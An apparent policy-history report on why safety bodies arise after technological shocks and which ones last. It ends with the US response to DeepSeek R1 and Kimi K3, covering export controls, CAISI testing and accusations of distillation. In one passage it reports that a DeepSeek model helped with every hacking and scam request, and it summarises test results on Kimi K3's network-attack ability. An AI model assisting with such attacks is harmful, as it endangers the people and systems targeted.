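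| ESPRIT (European Community, 1984–98) | Cooperation among European firms | 1.5 billion ecus (the euro's forerunner) for the first phase, half of it public | Merged into general European research funding |
| SEMATECH (American chipmakers, 1987) | Better chip manufacturing | About $100 million a year in public money until 1996, matched by members | Outlived its subsidy by almost twenty years |

SEMATECH fits the list least well. It was a reply to Japanese memory chips, which already existed and were taking American firms' customers.

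The Japanese project produced machines with hundreds of processors. But ordinary chips improved so quickly that special hardware for logic lost its advantage, and writing down human knowledge as rules took far more work than its enthusiasts had expected. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone.

The American response had much the same trouble. DARPA, the research agency that began as ARPA after Sputnik, promised the army a self-driving vehicle, the air force an electronic assistant for pilots and the navy a system to help manage battles. By 1987 the vehicle could follow a test road at about the speed of a bicycle. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman recount in *Strategic Computing* (2002) that Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, had wanted a much larger programme for his own reasons, and that the agency's director found the Japanese threat useful in selling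 it to Congress. This resembles the pattern Kingdon described, in which advocates use a new problem to promote a plan they already have.

SEMATECH has the best claim to success, since American chipmakers regained their lead in world sales in the early 1990s, but economists disagree about how much credit it deserves. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that membership had reduced companies' own research spending by about 9%, possibly because they had stopped duplicating one another's work or because public money had replaced some of theirs. The most durable result of the episode may be a 1984 law, still in force, that reduced the antitrust penalties for joint research. Congress passed it to make consortia like MCC safer for their members.

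### Was there anything to oversee?

None of these programmes created a body to examine the dangers of intelligent machines, but Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that began among researchers in Palo Alto, did raise the subject. In the mid-1980s it argued that DARPA's plans would tempt commanders to trust unreliable software with decisions that had to be made in minutes, possibly including nuclear ones. Its members feared that the machines would not work well enough, whereas the programmes had been funded because of nearly the opposite fear.

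That danger was real, but it didn't obviously need a new institution. The Pentagon could refuse to buy a system that failed its trials, and in 1983 Congress had created an independent office there to test new weapons. An AI safety institute founded that year would have had little to test, and it would probably have lost its budget when enthusiasm for AI collapsed at the end of the decade. It is hard to call its absence a failure, and the computing race is poor evidence that rivalry crowds out oversight, because there was so little oversight to crowd out. The nuclear case is much stronger evidence, because the AEC went ahead despite specific dangers its own experts had identified.

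Computing did get a different kind of safety body, in response to a domestic incident rather than to competition from Japan. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the internet and disabled thousands of computers. Within weeks DARPA had funded a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University to warn operators about flaws and help them recover.

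The table sets these cases beside Sputnik and counts the years from each shock to the first separate safety body.

| Shock | First response | Capability bodies | Safety bodies | Years | What triggered them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 | Hydrogen bomb programme | AEC (already existed) | Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1961); safety board for weapons plants (1988) | 12 for arms control, 39 for the plants | Arms talks; Chernobyl and contamination at American sites |
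| Foreign progress on civil reactors, 1953–54 | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | AEC, with a wider role | NRC (1975) | About 20 | Distrust of the AEC, then the oil embargo |
| Sputnik, 1957 | Satellite launches and new agencies | NASA, ARPA | Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (1967) | About 10 | Apollo 1 fire |
| Fifth Generation, 1981–82 | Research programmes | MCC | None for AI; CERT for internet security (1988) | About 6, for internet security only | Morris's program |

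## Why do some bodies created in a crisis last?

Most of the federal agencies the United States created in the half-century after the Second World War had ended by 1997. Those that last tend to be backed by a law and by organised supporters. It is hard to tell whether the law or the supporters matter more, because historians mostly write about the agencies that survived.

### How long agencies live

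Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, found some support for the old saying that government agencies never die. He listed 175 organisations that existed inside US executive departments in 1923, and 148 of them (85%) were still there in 1973.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He studied 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and listed in the government's official directory, excluding advisory, multilateral and research bodies. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended (59%, though the article prints 62%). He counted an agency as terminated if the government closed it along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Only renaming an agency, or moving it whole into a larger one, did not count.

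The two results differ mainly because Kaufman and Lewis chose their samples differently. Lewis followed each agency from its creation, while Kaufman compared two lists made fifty years apart, so an agency that opened in 1933 and closed in 1943 was on neither. Many organisations on Kaufman's 1923 list had already survived their early years, and he looked only at agencies inside executive departments, which may protect them better than independence does.

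New Deal organisations suggest how many short-lived bodies Kaufman's method could miss. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, traced 63 organisations that the US government created between 1933 and 1936, during the Depression. About half lasted no more than 12 years, so they began and ended between Kaufman's two dates. Sixteen still existed in 2007.

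Whether a body counts as having lasted also depends on how survival is defined. In 1976 Washington Monthly's *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* complained that the Federal Energy Administration, created as a temporary response to the Arab oil embargo, had become permanent. A year later Congress folded it into the new Department of Energy. By Lewis's definition the agency was short-lived, although most of its work continued. *Organizational Demography* describes an approach that treats even a change of name as an act of political control, and a review by Kuipers found that the results of survival studies do not form a consistent picture, partly because scholars count different things.

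### When the risk is highest

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed that an agency's risk of being closed should start low, rise to a peak and then fall. Politicians first have to learn whether the agency is any good, and they learn mostly from rare bad news, such as a scandal or a failed programme. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so they wait until the bad news is serious enough to justify it. If an agency goes years without a disaster, they have little reason to close it. An older theory held that the risk is highest at birth and falls as agencies gain clients and allies.

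They tested this on 398 of the agencies in Lewis's data, excluding temporary ones, and found roughly that shape. The timing of the peak is uncertain, since the article gives it as five years in the abstract and 12 in the conclusion. In the year-by-year estimates, the difference between the first year and the fifth is only just significant at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual 5%. Still, one year is clearly too early to call a body durable.

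Politics strongly affected whether agencies survived in Lewis's study. An agency's risk of termination was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office at its creation. If one party had controlled both Congress and the White House when the agency began and the other party now controlled both, the risk more than tripled. The risk was also roughly two and a half times as high in wartime. This is because Congress has let wartime presidents reorganise the government, which means a new emergency can endanger bodies created in an earlier one.

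In any given year, an agency created by an act of Congress was about half as likely to end as one that rested on executive action. For example, if an agency without a statute has a 6% chance of ending each year, its chance of lasting ten years is 0.94¹⁰, or 54%. At half that annual risk, the chance is 74%. Some of the difference may come from the support needed to pass a law rather than from the law itself.

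The New Deal bodies are closer to the subject here, since all of them began in a crisis. Of those that ended, 83% did so while the Democrats, who had created them, held both the presidency and Congress. Eight were relief organisations, which lasted eight years on average, against 31 for the rest. Economic recovery can threaten a body created in an emergency as much as a hostile president can. Bodies created by law lasted 37 years on average and the others 23, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Boin and colleagues allowed for other factors.

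### Designed by opponents

An agency can also survive without being able to do much. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1989 that American agencies are not designed to be effective, because their opponents help design them. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes on his essay, lists what opponents ask for, including political control over appointments, rights to appeal and delay, and a requirement that agencies justify decisions with "objective" assessments.

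An agency's supporters can weaken it as well. They know they may lose the next election, so they write rigid procedures into the law to protect the agency from their successors. Moe thought this had happened to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplaces. In his account, labour unions burdened it with awkward rules meant to force it to act, and business lobbyists got its work split among several bodies. If he is right, weaknesses written into an agency's founding statute may last as long as the agency does.

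Lewis found in later work that agencies last longer if they are outside existing departments and have heads who serve fixed terms, with a limit on how many can come from one party. These features insulate an agency from the president, though fixed terms offer less protection since the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on independent agencies. But in the New Deal data, insulation took years to help. Agencies run by a board or commission were more likely to end than others for about six and a half years, and less likely after that. Independence from other agencies became an advantage after about five and a half years. Perhaps a young agency needs a powerful patron's support more than it needs insulation.

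### When the public loses interest

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described the issue-attention cycle. People discover a problem with alarm and expect to solve it quickly. Then they learn what a solution would require, and their interest drifts to something else. Downs thought that the institutions created during the enthusiastic stage almost always persisted, but Lewis's figures suggest he was optimistic.

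The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government works like a ratchet. It grows in a war or depression and shrinks afterwards, but not all the way back, partly because people have got used to its new powers. Higgs regretted this lasting growth. His theory is more about the government's powers than its agencies. The War Industries Board, which directed American manufacturing during the First World War, closed within two months of the armistice, but in 1933 Roosevelt's officials used it as a model for a new agency to manage industry in peacetime.

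John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that financial regulation tightens after a crash and then loosens, unlike the ratchet Higgs describes. Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, calls this pattern the "regulatory sine curve". Banks are few, rich and well organised, while the investors and taxpayers who would gain from regulation are scattered. A crash makes the public angry enough for a politician to organise these scattered groups and pass a law. Then the anger fades, and the banks get the law weakened through soft rules, mild enforcement and eventually amendments.

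The length of the wave varies greatly. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) contrasts the banking and securities laws that followed the 1929 crash with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The earlier laws lasted about half a century without much change, while Congress and regulators began to cut back Dodd-Frank within a few years. Dodd-Frank put banks with at least $50 billion in assets under close supervision, and Congress later raised the threshold to $250 billion. Coffee admits that the original threshold was probably too low. He suggests that the 1929 crash produced more vivid villains, whereas few voters have any feeling about how much a large bank should be allowed to borrow. In Europe, reform came more slowly but deregulation did not follow, possibly because no single party can control the whole European Union.

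The political scientist Eric Patashnik argued in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) that a reform can escape this decline if it changes who has a stake in the policy. The 1990 law on acid rain gave power companies tradable permits to emit sulphur dioxide, and companies that had bought permits or installed cleaner equipment then had reason to defend the system. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes but created no comparable group to keep them closed, and Congress gradually opened new ones. Patashnik's theory is the most useful of these to someone designing an institution, because it suggests giving groups a stake in the institution while the public is still paying attention.

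### Should crisis laws expire?

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014) that Congress has to act before anyone knows what caused a financial crisis, so it adopts ready-made proposals designed for other problems. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, for instance, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required independent audit committees, although little research suggested that they prevented bad audits. Congress is then slow to correct such mistakes, and *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, a postscript to the same argument, calls the result a one-way ratchet. Romano therefore wants crisis laws to expire unless Congress reviews and renews them, and wants regulators to be able to grant exemptions and run small experiments in the meantime.

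Blackman (2011) makes a similar argument in *Regulating After Crises* about the Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Several of its most disputed provisions had expiry dates, so Congress had to debate them again in a calmer atmosphere. It made 14 of the 16 expiring provisions permanent in 2006.

Coffee accepts that crisis laws are often flawed, but he thinks that organised interests win in calm periods and that there would usually be no reform without a crisis. He argues that an expiry date would give banks a second chance to defeat a law once voters had stopped paying attention.

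Romano and Coffee even disagree about the same clause of Sarbanes-Oxley, which made outside auditors vouch for a company's internal controls. Romano complains that Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies. Coffee says that regulators and Congress cut the clause back quickly, starting in 2006. Romano looks mainly at the text of the statute, which is slow to change, while Coffee also considers how regulators apply it.

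If a law expires unless Congress renews it, opponents can end it by delaying a vote. Congress could instead be required to review the law, which would stay in force until legislators changed it. This would meet much of Romano's complaint about ignorance, but opponents would have to win a vote. There is little evidence on whether expiry dates work as intended. Only 11 of the 63 New Deal bodies had one, and Boin and colleagues found no significant effect on how long the bodies lasted.

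Better preparation would also help. Britain had a plan for reforming its insolvency law before the pandemic and hurriedly passed a version of it in 2020. *Mid-Crisis Restructuring Law Reform in the United Kingdom* finds that the law departed from the plan in undesirable ways and that officials lost the chance to consider how it would fit the existing system. So besides having a proposal ready, as Kingdon advises, someone needs to work out in advance how it would fit existing law.

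### Drugs and aircraft

In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide. The company's chemist had dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and the medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No law required the company to test the medicine for safety. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not.

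A bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. After the deaths, Congress added a requirement that companies give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and Roosevelt signed the law in June 1938. The company could then sell the drug unless the FDA objected within a set period, normally 60 days.

That law was in force when an American company applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative from Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. In the United States, where the company had given doctors samples, officials counted 17 affected births.

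Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959, and his bill was in trouble until newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. The version Congress passed that October required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and it ended approval by default, but it did little about prices.

This closely fits Romano's description of crisis laws. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so a test of effectiveness did not address what had gone wrong. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the rule had sharply reduced the number of new drugs and done patients more harm than good. But the rule has lasted for more than sixty years, and the controlled trials it required are now the usual way to find out whether a medicine works, so a law can be worth keeping even if it was a poor match for the crisis that produced it.

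Patashnik's theory helps explain why the FDA's powers have lasted. Doctors and insurers came to rely on its judgement, and established drug companies benefited from a test that competitors also had to pass. Since 1992 companies have also paid fees towards the cost of reviewing their drugs. Congress must renew these fees every five years and so far always has. The fees give the FDA steadier funding, but also a reason to keep the companies satisfied.

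Aviation followed a similar course. On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. In much of American airspace, pilots still had to see and avoid one another. A presidential adviser recommended a single independent aviation agency in 1957, but Congress did not create one until August 1958, after two collisions between military jets and airliners that spring had killed about 60 more people. The agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), moved intact into the new Department of Transportation in 1967, so it survived by Lewis's definition.

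Airlines needed the FAA because they could hardly expand jet service if passengers feared collisions. For decades the FAA also had a legal duty to promote aviation, which created a conflict of interest much like the Atomic Energy Commission's. Congress removed most of that duty in 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people.

### Two that ended

Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961, and the agency worked on the main nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Its director had a statutory right to advise the president, but it had only a few hundred staff and few supporters other than specialists. In the 1990s Senator Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, pressed to abolish it. President Clinton agreed to merge it into the State Department in April 1997, days before a Senate vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Helms opposed.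 *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004) dates the merger to 1999. The work continued, but arms control lost an advocate who was independent of the State Department.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972, advised legislators on the effects of new technologies. Its board had equal numbers from each party and each chamber, which was about as much protection from partisanship as a congressional office could get. When Republicans took control of Congress in 1995, they stopped its funding, though Congress never repealed the law that created it. The Republicans said they were saving money, but according to Carpenter and Lewis, many of them also resented the office's expansion into subjects such as health care.

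Both bodies were well past the age at which agencies are usually most at risk. Both also ended while different parties controlled the presidency and Congress, although Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies tend to be safer then. These averages are a poor guide to what will happen to any one agency.

### Victims, supporters and statutes

| Measure | Harm that preceded it | Who relied on it | Fate |
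|---|---|---|---|
| Drug safety review (1938) | More than 100 deaths | Doctors, patients, established drug companies | Survives, stronger |
| Drug effectiveness review (1962) | Thousands of birth defects, mostly abroad | The same groups, and insurers | Survives |
| Federal aviation agency (1958) | 128 deaths in 1956, about 60 in 1958 | Airlines, pilots, passengers | Survives inside a department |
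| Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1961) | None directly | Negotiators and specialists | Merged into the State Department in 1999 |
| Office of Technology Assessment (1972) | None directly | Some legislators and researchers | Lost its funding in 1995 |

The size of the shock explains very little. The Grand Canyon collision led to a lasting safety institution, even though it was a much smaller event than Sputnik, which led to none for almost a decade. Statute doesn't explain which measures lasted either, because all five rested on acts of Congress. Lewis's larger sample suggests that a statute helps, but these cases show that it is not enough.

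Visible victims and a supporting constituency both fit every case in the table, so the table cannot show which matters more. NASA and ARPA are evidence for the constituency. Nobody had died when the government created them, but they soon had contractors, laboratories and military users who wanted them to continue. Victims seem to matter most at the start, because they make people see a technology as dangerous. Baumgartner and Jones would expect overseers to have a chance to step in at that point.

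Even strong support from industry may not save an agency. The Civil Aeronautics Board set airline fares and routes under a 1938 law, and most large airlines wanted to keep it. Congress deregulated the industry in 1978 anyway, and the board closed at the start of 1985. The FAA may have lasted partly because people would quickly notice its absence. If air traffic controllers stopped work, flights would stop the same day, whereas the Office of Technology Assessment could close without disrupting anyone's business. Companies might defend an AI testing body for the same reason if they could not release or insure their products without its results.

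This analysis rests on very few cases. If a coin toss decided whether each of the five measures had some feature, that feature would match survival perfectly one time in 32. With five such features, the chance of at least one perfect match is about 15%. The actual risk of a false pattern is higher, because scholars already know which measures survived when they choose which features to look for.

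Survivorship bias makes the problem worse. Lewis points out that people remember the old agencies that still exist and forget ones like the Grain Futures Administration and the US Shipping Board. The FDA and the FAA are famous partly because they lasted, and disasters that led to a bill but no agency are even harder to find. The New Deal study avoids some of this bias by starting from a full list of the bodies the government created, three-quarters of which are gone.

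## How did the United States respond to DeepSeek and Kimi K3?

By December 2026, the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips abroad, after nearly two years of hesitation, and CAISI had taken on testing Chinese models. But neither DeepSeek's R1 nor Moonshot's Kimi K3 had led the government to create a new safety body. Neither model had visibly hurt anyone when it alarmed Washington, so people who wanted oversight had no victims to point to, unlike advocates of drug regulation after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths of 1937.

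### The Sputnik label

American shares lost about $1 trillion a week after R1's release, $589 billion of it at Nvidia, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" on 26 January 2025, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, repeated the phrase in the Senate the next day. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a speech of a few sentences, Schumer called DeepSeek "precisely why" he had made AI a priority in the previous Congress and said he hoped that work would continue. He used the shock to support an agenda he already had, much as Senator Hill did with student aid after Sputnik.

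In a commentary for CSIS, Yasir Atalan rejected the Sputnik label. He pointed out that the Soviets had built Sputnik largely without American expertise, in a contest where each side guarded its technology. DeepSeek, by contrast, drew on American research and then published R1's weights, so American companies could study and use them. Atalan also thought investors had misread the news, because cheaper training would lead more companies to train models and probably increase demand for Nvidia's chips.

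Yet Atalan's advice was much the same as that of people who accepted the label. He called for more AI infrastructure, support for open-source developers and better-targeted export controls, and warned that the next Chinese advance might deserve the label. He also proposed that the government invest in programmes to evaluate new models, which few others suggested at the time.

The comparison between DeepSeek's R1 and Sputnik works better for the politics than for the institutions. In both cases, politicians used the news to promote plans they already had. But the US government created NASA and ARPA within a year of Sputnik, and nothing comparable in the year after R1.

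### What Washington did after R1

Two of the largest acceleration measures that people associate with R1 had begun before the market fell on 27 January 2025. Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres, on 21 January. He ordered the AI Action Plan on 23 January, and his administration published it on 23 July. Its promises of faster permits for data centres and fewer regulations also matched his campaign policy.

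Some parts of the plan are easier to connect to DeepSeek. The plan encouraged American companies to release open-weight models, a field where R1 had made a Chinese company prominent. It also directed CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to look for security weaknesses in adversaries' AI systems.

The effort to deny China advanced chips was much less consistent. Days after the crash, the leaders of the House committee on China urged the administration to consider restricting the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 export controls. The Commerce Department began requiring licences for the chip in April 2025, which stopped sales, but in July it told Nvidia that it would grant them. The department loosened its controls further in January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from its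 export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), introduced case-by-case review for licences to export certain advanced chips to China, which BIS had previously presumed it would refuse.

In 2025, an interagency committee also approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying listed companies without a licence. But the Commerce Department had still not published the listing by June 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, a Reuters report. The department had also held off listing more than 100 other companies. Officials feared a new quarrel with Beijing, which controls rare earth minerals that American manufacturers need.

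This counts against the idea that fear of a rival leads a government straight to denying it technology. Models of arms races usually leave out trade, and in 2025 China could retaliate against American industry in ways that the Soviet Union never could. A more ambitious set of chip controls, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. President Biden's Commerce Department published it on 13 January 2025, a week before R1 came out (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025), so it was not a reaction to R1. Trump's officials announced in May 2025, after the R1 shock, that they would not enforce it.

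Congress responded mostly by investigating. In April 2025 a House science subcommittee held a hearing on DeepSeek, whose witnesses included Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. That same month, the House committee on China published a report. HSToday's *DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage and Export Control Evasion* summarises its findings, including that DeepSeek had very probably distilled American models illegally. The committee wanted wider export controls and better preparation for "strategic surprise" from advanced AI.

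Other officials tried to keep DeepSeek off government equipment. Texas barred it from state devices on 31 January 2025, and members of the House introduced a bill in February to do the same for federal devices. The Department of Homeland Security later excluded DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. These measures were a form of hardening, and probably the clearest example of reactive policy after R1, since few officials had reason to ban DeepSeek before it became popular.

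CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department held the results for months while its leaders failed to decide what to do with them. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official who saw this happen, describes the delay. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025, more than eight months after R1 appeared. One of the models complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. These findings would have been more useful in February, when companies were deciding whether to adopt R1.

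### What Kimi K3 could do

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model became the first from China to lead Frontend Code Arena, a ranking based on blind comparisons of code for the parts of a website that users see. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in these tests and outranked Claude Opus 4.8 in a broader text ranking, at about 40% lower cost than Opus.

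Unlike R1, K3 was not cheap. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman, 2026) that Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens, more than the price of some versions of the leading American models. An ordinary computer cannot run K3, so most companies that download it have to use cloud servers, almost all of which use American chips.

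CAISI and Britain's UK AISI published a joint test of K3's hacking ability on 23 July, a week after its release and four days before Moonshot posted the weights. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 trailed the best American models by a wide margin:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best earlier open-weight model (GLM-5.2) | Most capable American models |
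|---|---|---|---|
| Score for developing attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws for which the model gained full ability to run its own code | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the result shows that K3 can attack small, poorly defended systems once someone gives it initial access. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so those models would have been less helpful to the public for hacking than the table suggests.

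Before K3, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put recent open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. McGuire estimated that China was 6 to 8 months behind in AI generally.

The speed of the joint test is the best evidence that the government learned something between the two shocks. K3 was also the first Chinese model to receive a standalone assessment from UK AISI. CAISI had already evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025, so its staff had experience with the company's models when officials wanted an answer quickly.

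### Did Moonshot copy Claude?

A developer distills a rival's model by training its own model on the rival model's answers to hundreds of thousands or millions of questions. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller ones, but American developers prohibit competitors from distilling theirs.

Within days of K3's release, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to build it. He also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with restricted Nvidia chips and using others in Thailand. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection (The Indian Express, *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*). Moonshot said K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture.

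The public evidence that Moonshot distilled Fable is mixed. McGuire noted that K3 often identifies itself as Claude and writes in a similar style to Fable. But a model can pick up Claude's name from the large amount of Claude-written text now on the internet. Anthropic had linked 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot by February 2026, which suggests a habit of distillation, but those exchanges predate Fable's release in June.

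China's Commerce Ministry also argued that Chinese models follow American ones too quickly for distillation to explain them (CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). K3 came out less than seven weeks after Fable, which is too soon for Fable to have shaped K3's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. But there may have been enough time to use Fable in post-training, which refines how the model handles particular tasks. Moonshot could also have used earlier versions of Claude.

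Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by several Chinese companies. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the total across all the companies would be about 200 billion tokens, or 1.3% of the 15.5 trillion that Moonshot used to train Kimi K2, K3's predecessor. The exchanges could still matter a lot, because worked examples of difficult reasoning are much more valuable for training than the average web page.

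The hacking tests did not settle whether the accusation was true. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treated K3's weakness at hacking as support for the accusation, since a copied model might do well only on the kinds of task it had copied. But an original model half a year behind could plausibly have the same weakness. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, gave most of the credit for K3 to Moonshot's talent, infrastructure and resources.

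American security agencies went much further in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that distillation was the core of the development strategy of Chinese companies including DeepSeek and Moonshot, and assessed that the Chinese government probably knew about it. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies also disputed DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost because it left out the cost of the distilled data.

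Later reporting suggests that distillation helped Moonshot considerably but isn't enough to explain K3. People familiar with Moonshot and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, told Reuters that American safeguards against distillation had slowed both companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* carries their account, including a claim that Moonshot had turned to distilling models from Google and Meta.

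The Chinese ministry denied the accusation, saying that Washington had no evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It said China would take "all measures necessary" if sanctions harmed its interests. The argument over theft also shifted attention in Washington toward punishing those responsible. People who saw K3 as evidence that a dangerous ability was spreading had a reason to test models and protect networks instead.

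### Threats and what followed

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies whose distillation amounted to theft. Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models. Officials discussed banning American cloud companies from doing business with the models' developers.

Several of these ideas predated K3. In the summer of 2025, the Commerce Department had circulated draft rules against Chinese open-weight models, and other officials had discussed an order making American hosts legally responsible for them. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*, drawing on Axios, reports that colleagues who feared too much regulation had blocked the drafts. By July 2026, some of those colleagues had left. K3 gave the remaining advocates another chance, as Kingdon's theory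 of policy windows would predict.

Supporters of restrictions lost again, at least for a time. On 22 July, 179 startups urged Trump not to cut off foreign models, and 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a letter against premature restrictions on open weights. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* cites New York Times reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. The administration then turned to making American models more competitive. Both sides had commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to cheaper ones.

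By mid-November the government had still taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies, according to CNA's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Officials were discussing whether to require American companies to disclose on their websites that they used Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, runs its customer service agent partly on Alibaba's Qwen. A federal website had also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

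The one substantial restriction was a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on 19 November 2026. The United States had restricted sales of the best American chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could apparently still legally rent time on the same chips in data centres outside China. The rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s provide. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre later starts serving Chinese customers.

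K3 was only part of the reason for the new BIS rule. BIS had promised a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule since early 2025, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces the rental loophole to wording from October 2023. In May, before K3, BIS (2026) had also issued guidance on chips for Chinese-owned companies abroad. Kratsios's claim about Thailand probably made the loophole harder to ignore. But the rule came four months after K3 and only days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so the pressure came from outside the bureau that normally writes such rules.

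The rule may slow Chinese developers more than anything Washington did after R1. A person with knowledge of Moonshot told Reuters that the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Operators that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. But BIS will decide case by case and could still approve many of them. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese chips can support long training runs instead.

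### Sacks and the approval gates

The day after K3's release, David Sacks argued that American restrictions on AI would only help China catch up, because China would not adopt similar ones. Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI chief but still advised him, wrote that a Chinese model was now at or near the frontier while the United States was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed giving the government power to block models that failed independent safety tests.

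When officials began to consider banning Chinese models, Sacks wrote that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump under pressure from all sides*. He had raised the alarm himself days earlier, but he opposed new rules both times.

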